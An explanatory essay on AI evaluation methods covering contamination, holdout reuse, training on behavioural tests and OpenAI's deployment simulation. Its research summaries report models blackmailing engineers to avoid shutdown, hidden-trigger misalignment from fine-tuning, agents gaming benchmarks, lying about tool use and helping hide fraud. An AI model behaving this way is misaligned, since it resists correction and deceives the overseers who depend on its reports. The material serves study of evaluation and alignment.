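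For propensities, the evaluator changes the incentive by degrees. Suppose a user asks the clinic's chatbot how to get a prescription-only sedative without a prescription. In one version she gives no reason, in the next she hasn't slept for two nights, and in the last her doctor is also away and she is desperate. The evaluator runs each version with and without a notice that a pharmacist reads the conversations. A hundred replies to each of the six prompts would show roughly how much, if at all, pleading or supervision changes the answer. Voudouris and colleagues expect that, for many propensities, the behaviour won't become steadily more common as the incentive grows. Here, a model might well become more suspicious as the pleading gets more dramatic.

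Researchers at Google have tested social tendencies on a much larger scale, although without grading the incentives. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started with 260 statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion". They kept the 161 that could apply to a chatbot giving advice and used a language model to turn each into 16 situational judgment tests, short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which fits the statement. In one scenario, a user needs $500 back from a sister who has just lost her job. Human checks left 2,357 scenarios. For each scenario, ten people chose an action and 25 models each gave 20 replies in their own words. Another model then sorted the replies into the two actions.

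When people split about evenly, the models still mostly recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they are comparing ten different people with one model that answered twenty times. One person asked twenty times might be just as consistent. The results are easier to interpret where people agreed. Some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15% to 20% of those cases.

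The models also described themselves as less impulsive than their advice was. Agreeing with a statement about impulsiveness and recommending an impulsive action are different behaviours, so measuring one doesn't establish the other. The prompts encouraged the models to commit to one action, so the findings may not apply to ordinary use, where a model might lay out both sides. To get a response curve from these scenarios, a researcher would have to vary one of them along a scale, perhaps by raising the sister's debt from $50 to $5,000.

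### Predicting success from rated demands

Controlled variation works well for one kind of problem, but users give language models thousands of different tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to describe them all on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is, which helps to detect memorised answers, and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get completely right than one, although they demand no more mathematical ability.

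GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. This gave each question 18 numbers, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) represents as a point in 18 dimensions. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success against each demand. For each curve, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the one being plotted, so that other difficulties would not distort the result. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail on a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability.

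They then trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, given the question's 18 ratings and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the predictor had seen no questions from the task, and 0.75 when it had seen none from the benchmark. Across these three conditions, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from 1 percentage point to 2 and then 4.

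A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. So the ratings seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft, whose researchers co-wrote the study, says in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

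The study comes close to the method that Voudouris and colleagues recommend (José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both). It rates demands independently of the tested models' results, and one model's ability scores don't depend on which others took the test. But the questions came from existing benchmarks, where demands vary along with many other features. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. Confirming that would require raising a single demand in otherwise identical questions and checking that success falls as predicted. The scales also didn't go high enough for the best models. Models such as OpenAI's o1 still succeeded on a good share of the questions at level 5, so today's stronger models would need harder questions. Predictions for reasoning models also got worse on new benchmarks, by 0.05 to 0.11.

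### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Recent experiments with fine-tuned models show that test results can depend heavily on a condition the evaluator leaves out. They build on work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix many harmless examples into the training data, and it seems to work on the standard test questions.

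Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the remedy with pairs of nearly identical prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry". It gave harmless suggestions to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

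The effect was larger with code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the questions included an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction, so the formatting alone did not cause them. When a model trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate with the instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still ten times the rate without it.

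A third remedy adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour seem requested, so that the model has less to learn from it. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 partly on answers matching Hitler's biography, paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They set aside one copy that kept the persona even without the instruction. The other nine nearly always claimed to be Hitler with the instruction and almost never without it. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never gave his name and others gave it up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random seeds.

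The effects varied with the starting model. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave 7.1% misaligned answers to prompts with a similar teaching purpose when the starting model was GPT-4.1, but 0.3% when it was GPT-4o. Still, anyone who had tested these models only on the standard questions would have approved nearly all of them. The researchers created them on purpose, but a developer who mixes training data from many places could produce something similar by accident.

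The condition that matters can also be a setting outside the prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the model 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would take more resources or influence than it needed. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money.

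With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers chose the unselfish option about as often as one trained only on correct answers (a difference of 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero). With reasoning off, the same model did so 30 points less often. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. In another run, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut a 21-point difference to 5. Averaging could also hide the problem. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw clear changes in particular tendencies, but the overall score across seven of them stayed the same.

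Kaplan concludes that the change was there all along, and that results without reasoning show what training did. In philosophical terms, reasoning would mask the disposition, as padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking. He also suggests that, because the training examples contained no reasoning, fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. In that case, the model may simply behave differently in the two settings, with neither revealing a more real disposition. Under either explanation, he recommends testing both settings and reporting which one produced each result. The study has a single author, who tested two small models and decided himself which answers counted as aligned. However, he measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed, and 30 points is far outside that range.

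### When nobody knows which conditions matter

One objection is that the four steps require knowledge nobody has. Physicists know that force breaks glass, but there is no established theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model or what leads one to deceive. Voudouris and colleagues agree, and reply that finding this out is the main scientific task. Early thermometer makers had wrong theories of heat but still made progress because their assumptions were explicit enough to correct.

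The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a partial theory can still be tested. An evaluator can hold back some tasks, predict the results and see how far off the predictions are. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues report is a measurement of this kind. They attribute the fall to gaps in the combinations of demands their questions covered and to a shortage of very hard questions, both of which further work could fix.

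A random sample is enough to estimate the failure rate for the source it came from, but predictions beyond that source require a theory. This matters most for behaviour that is too dangerous to test directly. For such behaviour, Voudouris and colleagues suggest extrapolating from harmless tasks with a similar structure, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They admit that the main difficulty is finding conditions that the safe and dangerous tasks share.

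The objection is strongest for conditions that nobody thought to vary. Few people would guess that an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make a model claim to be Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers because they had made the training data. A developer can likewise search its training records for odd groups of examples and write test prompts that resemble them. An outside evaluator who can't see those records would have no particular reason to test, for example, questions about fishing trips.

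## Keeping test items unseen

The calculations about 90 random questions and 9,815 sentence pairs assumed that the test items had no influence on the model. But test items, or close copies of them, can get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. An outside evaluator who can't see the developer's training records can't check for this. Developers can also keep the items out of training but use the scores to choose between versions of the model. A held-out item is one that played no part in training or in any choice made while developing the model.

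### Newly written arithmetic problems

GSM8K's problems have been public since 2021, so later web text used to train models may include them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, estimated how much this had raised the scores of models of the time. GSM-Symbolic varies old problems, whereas their test set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 new ones that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This and other checks cut 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with large numbers.

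Lower scores on the new problems would suggest contamination only if those problems were no harder than the ones in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

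Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at nearly every size, as did many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

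But a model that has seen the test items may have been able to solve many of them anyway. Phi-2's score fell 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen these particular ones. An evaluator who finds test items in the training data therefore still has to measure how much they raised the score.

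### Bug fixes that models could recite

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The original repairs are public, and many developers train models on the projects' code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which had released the set in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it.

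OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly include, so a good programmer who didn't already know about it would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this setting around version 4.1.

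OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

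These recitations are good evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. They don't show how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI says models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate the effect on scores. Measuring that effect would require a matching set of new tasks, like GSM1k for arithmetic.

The audit also found that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. Some tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. The rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower because the auditors chose tasks that were hard for o3, but even if the rest had no serious flaws, about 82 tasks (16%)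 would be flawed. On these tasks, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that is only good at programming.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. In a later audit, however, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so the new set needed checking as much as the old one.

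### The best of a thousand coin-flippers

Developers can make a test score misleading by using it to choose among many models, even if they never train on the test items. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models on the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and every model answers by flipping a coin. The average score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The best of the 1,000 scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is 55%, but the model that got it would still get about 50% on new questions. If the developer had tested only one model, 55% would be strong evidence of some ability, since a coin-flipper has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching it.

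This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of a million coin-flippers would score just under 58%. But it grows much faster if the developer uses the scores to build new candidates. Suppose the developer reverses every answer of the models that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 models by majority vote. The combined model would score about 79% on the test but 50% on new questions.

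Organisers of machine learning competitions have this problem whenever they publish running scores. Many round the scores or limit how often people can submit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call such measures poorly understood and propose a leaderboard algorithm with proven guarantees. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a more general solution called Thresholdout. It is a program that stands between the developer and the held-out items, and it works as follows:

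1. The developer can train on one set of examples and study it freely. Only the program can see a held-out set from the same source.
2. The developer submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, say 1 percentage point adjusted by a small random amount, the program returns the accuracy on the developer's own set.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added. It also takes one off a fixed budget and adjusts the threshold at random again.
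5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If a model scores 90% on the visible set and 89.6% on the held-out set, the program would normally return 90%, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the scores are 90% and 82%, it might return 81.7%. The noise keeps any single held-out item from having much effect on a reply, so the developer can't tailor a model to particular items. The majority-vote trick would fail because it depends on a thousand small differences, which the program either hides or counts against the budget.

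Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models a developer can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few enough of them are over-fitted. However, the proof is very conservative. For 1,000 models, with up to ten over-fitted and a margin of error of 5 points, its formulas require more than eight million held-out items. A benchmark of 500 tasks is too small for this guarantee, although hiding small differences would still slow the leak of information about the held-out items.

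### Ten years of testing on the same images

For almost a decade, researchers tuned image classifiers by reusing the same test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, in addition to the 10,000 in the rebuilt ImageNet test described earlier. The drop in accuracy varied much more between models on CIFAR-10 (3% to 15%) than on ImageNet (11% to 14%).

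They split the change in a model's error into three parts. If S is the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ are the sources the two sets came from, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

where L is the error rate. The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test, the second is the difference between the two sources, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about 1 percentage point either way.

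Comparing many models can help separate adaptation from a difference in sources, which a single model's scores can't do. Later models lost less accuracy on the new tests than earlier ones did. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The rankings also barely changed. AlexNet, a network from 2012, was 64th on both versions of ImageNet, and the top model on the old version came third on the new one.

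Much of the drop in ImageNet accuracy seems to have come from how the new test was built. The new test had to match the old one in how often paid workers agreed that an image fitted its label, and estimates of those rates are noisy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the rates again and corrected for the resulting bias, which left only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

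Reuse may have done so little harm partly because classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, each additional classifier would be another chance to score high by luck. A thousand classifiers that agree on most images provide far fewer such chances. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are highly similar and that this similarity lets a test set withstand more reuse, both in theory and in experiments. It leaves open whether the same is true of other tasks.

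Choosing models by their scores on an old test therefore seems to have done image researchers little harm, at least when they wanted to know which model was better. This is reassuring about ordinary tuning, but not about training on the test items, which the image researchers had not done, or about automated searches that try hundreds of methods against one score.

### What to hold out

A test item can be new in one respect and familiar in others. The clinic could set aside a random sample of last year's messages or all the messages about pregnancy, and good results on these two test sets would support different claims.

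| What is held out | Example for the clinic's chatbot | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | A random tenth of last year's messages | It does well on other messages from last year |
| Templates | Every question of the form "Can I take X with Y?" | It copes with question patterns it hasn't practised |
| Task family | All questions about medicines in pregnancy | Its skill carries over to a new subject |
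| Format | Booking appointments with a tool, after training only on chat | Its behaviour survives a change in the form of the task |
| Time period | Messages written after development ended | It copes with recent changes in what patients ask |
| Kind of behaviour | Hiding its own mistakes, after training only against flattery | Training changed something broader than the behaviour it targeted |

These don't form a single scale from easy to hard. GSM1k's problems, for example, were new but were deliberately written to match the format and difficulty of the old ones. The simplest protection against contamination is to test a model on text written after it was trained, since nobody can train on text that doesn't exist yet. The strictest version records the model's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. But a message from this morning may still be nearly identical to one from last year.

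Splitting a collection at random doesn't keep test items unseen if the collection contains many near-duplicates. Suppose a developer writes ten variations on each of 100 templates, then randomly picks 800 of the 1,000 questions for training and tests on the other 200. On average, a test question has about seven close relatives in the training data, and the chance that it has none is less than one in a million. If the variations don't change the answer, a lookup table with one answer per template could get nearly every test question right. It would appear to handle new questions, but it couldn't answer questions from a 101st template.

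The developer can avoid this by keeping all the variations of a template on the same side of the split. Holding out 20 whole templates would again give 200 test questions, but these may provide little more information than 20 independent questions. If a model always gets either all or none of a template's variations right, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or 8.9 percentage points. The usual calculation, which treats all 200 questions as independent, would give 2.8 points.

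### Training against a test of behaviour

Developers use tests of behaviour both to find problems and to show that they have fixed them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of this remedy on Claude Sonnet 4. That model's pretraining had finished before the blackmail research came out, so its pretraining data could not have included accounts of the test.

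The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers in the training conversations also discussed its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Someone who used only these three tests would have concluded that the misbehaviour was almost eliminated, but training on scenarios like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

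In another set of training conversations, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on this set improved the test results just as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. The test results are better evidence in this case because the training data differed from the test in both format and situation.

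Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's refusals. They worry about training on tests that are proxies for a broader failing, because this can remove the symptom that would have revealed the failing.

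A fixed test can also miss failures it wasn't designed to find. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in new simulated situations after Anthropic had reported progress on the blackmail tests. They found four other kinds of failure in models from several companies, including helping a user to hide fraud. Because they adjusted the scenarios to find failures, their figures don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

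Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, held out tests at several levels. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks, whose names they knew but whose test items they never saw. A further benchmark, which the agents did not know about, tested the same failure in new scenarios, on a new subject or in a new format. For hidden instructions, for instance, the agents worked with ordinary text tasks, while the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses tools.

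The agents' top-scoring method beat the untreated model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose which leading methods to study further. Because that choice could favour a method that had scored well by luck, they ran a final test that they had not used to make any choices. It used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation and converses with the model being tested. The chosen methods also reduced misbehaviour in this test for almost every failure.

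The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. On the benchmark for hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Each team improved its own score, but the average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero. No agent had seen a test item in either experiment, so keeping test items secret did not ensure that a higher score meant improvement on other benchmarks.

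The researchers found that agents deliberately cheated on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

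The researchers deliberately limited each held-out test to the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as different mechanisms. The successful transfers therefore support claims about new examples of a known failure, but not about failures that nobody has described yet.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. One attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the attempts were aimed at scoring well on that same audit, and this was the best of more than 50. Even if the auditing model writes new conversations each time, the auditing method and judging standard stay the same, and training can adapt to them. A fair comparison would need a different kind of audit.

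### What secrecy costs

A private test set is harder to train on but also harder to check. Three experts reviewed every task before OpenAI included it in SWE-bench Verified, yet dozens of the included tasks were flawed. Because the tasks were public, outsiders could also find such faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If a private set had the same faults, its users would see only that every model failed certain items, and might mistake this for a limit of the technology.

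Users also have to trust whoever holds the set. The holder could show the items to a favoured developer, drop items that make a particular model look bad, or publish only some of the results. A developer that writes and holds its own tests has an interest in how its models do. Even an honest holder may be unable to keep the items secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's computers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that companies don't usually train on such questions, but kept a few finished problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

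They also limited the need for trust by publishing 50 of the problems and promising to release the rest by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95% accuracy. Releasing the items lets outsiders look for errors, although only after people have relied on the scores. Whoever holds the items can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file at the start, so that anyone can later confirm that the released items are the original ones. After the release, developers can train on the items, so the evaluator needs a new set.

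## Replaying recorded conversations with a new model

Users of a popular chatbot send messages every day that its developer can use as new test items. OpenAI has replayed such conversations with new models to forecast how often they would misbehave after release, and has compared some of its forecasts with what happened.

Since before chatbots existed, companies that choose news articles or advertisements for web pages have used records of one system to evaluate another, and their researchers have worked out when this is possible.

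### What a log of clicks leaves out

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article for each visitor, chosen from a pool of about 20. Yahoo logged which article each visitor saw and whether they clicked on it. If engineers used this log to test a new rule for choosing articles, the rule would sometimes pick a different article from the one the visitor saw, and the log doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked on that one.

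Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, solved this with a log of visitors who had each seen an article picked at random. For each visit, if the new rule picks the article that the visitor actually saw, their method keeps the visit and counts any click. Otherwise it discards the visit. With K articles, the chance of keeping a visit is 1/K, whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the new rule's click rate. The log held about 40 million visits, of which about two million would be left for any one rule. The estimates for a rule that had also run live were very close to its live results with other visitors over the same ten days.

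This method has also been called replay, but it only looks for places where the old and new systems happened to do the same thing. It doesn't generate anything new.

The method depends on the random choice of articles. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on the advertisements in Microsoft's search engine, show why with a medical example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. A less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. But surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, who are easier to cure. If the treatments had been assigned at random, stone size could not have influenced which one a patient received.

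The old system doesn't have to choose every action equally often, as long as the evaluator knows its probabilities. Let x be a situation, a the action that the old system took and y the outcome. If the old system takes action a with probability p(a|x) and the new one would take it with probability p\*(a|x), the estimate from n logged cases is

(1/n) × Σ y × p\*(a|x) / p(a|x)

Suppose the clinic's old chatbot added a pharmacist's phone number to a random 10% of its answers, and a new version would add it to 50%. Each answer with the phone number counts five times (0.5/0.1), and each answer without it counts 0.56 times (0.5/0.9). If 60% of the patients who got the phone number and 40% of the others said their problem was solved, the estimate for the new version is 50%.

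This works only if the old system sometimes did what the new one would do, which statisticians call the overlap condition. If the old chatbot never gave the number, the formula divides by zero, and collecting more conversations from it doesn't help. If it gave the number once in 1,000 answers, each of those answers counts 500 times, so the result depends on a handful of patients. Bottou and colleagues drop the cases with the largest weights and calculate how far off the estimate could be as a result.

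### Why a new reply helps

For chatbots, the overlap condition seems impossible to meet. There are so many possible hundred-word replies that a new model will almost never write exactly what the old one wrote, so the Yahoo method would discard nearly every conversation.

Generating a new reply avoids this problem if the evaluator only wants to know something about the reply itself, such as whether it contains dangerous advice. A grader can check that for any reply, including one that no model has written before. Bottou and colleagues give the example of running a new image classifier on old labelled photographs and counting its errors. They say that this kind of replay requires knowing every causal step between the part that changes and the measured result.

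Recorded conversations can't answer many questions about a new chatbot. A clinic can check whether the new chatbot's reply is safe, but it can't work out whether the patient would have followed the advice or come back the next day unless it has cases in which the old chatbot gave similar advice.

The overlap problem also remains for the conversations themselves. If the new model can read X-rays and the old one couldn't, last month's log will contain few or no questions about X-rays. A bigger sample from the same month would not fix this. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) makes a similar objection to the Yahoo method. News articles stay active for a few hours to two days, and fewer people click on them as they age. A system that learns from clicks gets data from only about one visit in 20 during the test, so it has far less time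 to learn about an article than in real use. Adding more data doesn't help, because later data would be about different articles.

### OpenAI's five steps

In December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI published an early version of the method under the name "production evaluations". It supplied most of the kinds of misalignment that OpenAI's later forecasts cover. The company also put replay results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. In June, Williams and colleagues described the full method, now called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

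1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model, X, writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a list of categories and a grading prompt for each. The share of replies that the grader flags in category c, written r_c(X → Y), is their forecast of r_c(X), the rate after release.
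5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the two rates.

Most benchmarks have no equivalent of the fifth step. A score of 97% on a set of difficult prompts doesn't imply any particular failure rate in use, so nobody can later check the score against the failure rate observed in use.

The method estimates how often a grader would flag the new model's replies if people kept having the conversations they had in the previous period. The sample leaves out some of that period's conversations, including those with business customers, those with attached files, and those with users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

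Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all lies about tools, it will probably miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast can match the measured outcome perfectly while both are half the true rate. A match is therefore evidence that the replay was realistic, but little evidence that the grader was accurate. Grading several categories also requires the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't.

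### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. For the first three releases, the researchers already had the real rates when they ran the simulations. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories before looking at the outcomes. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine covered mostly deceptive behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task. These are six of the forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000:

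| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The hate category covers abusive or demeaning content about protected groups. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, they got a rate of 14.3 flagged replies per 100,000. Running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations gave 25.1, so they expected an increase. The real rate did rise, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.55, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of 2.2. With about 200,000 replies, a rate of 25.1 means about 50 flagged replies, which gives a standard error of 3.5 per 100,000. The real rate was about four standard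 errors above the forecast, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to assume that the previous model's rate would continue. The other used OpenAI's existing test of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. On that test, the share of unsafe replies in the hate category rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4, so this method also correctly pointed to an increase. The researchers converted such scores into rates by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models, which gave a forecast of 18.6 for hate.

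Across three releases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these figures as 92% and 54%. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the test showed no change and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. The ties are a weakness of the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes can't detect a change. But the gap depends heavily on one category, and only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. When the researchers included small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

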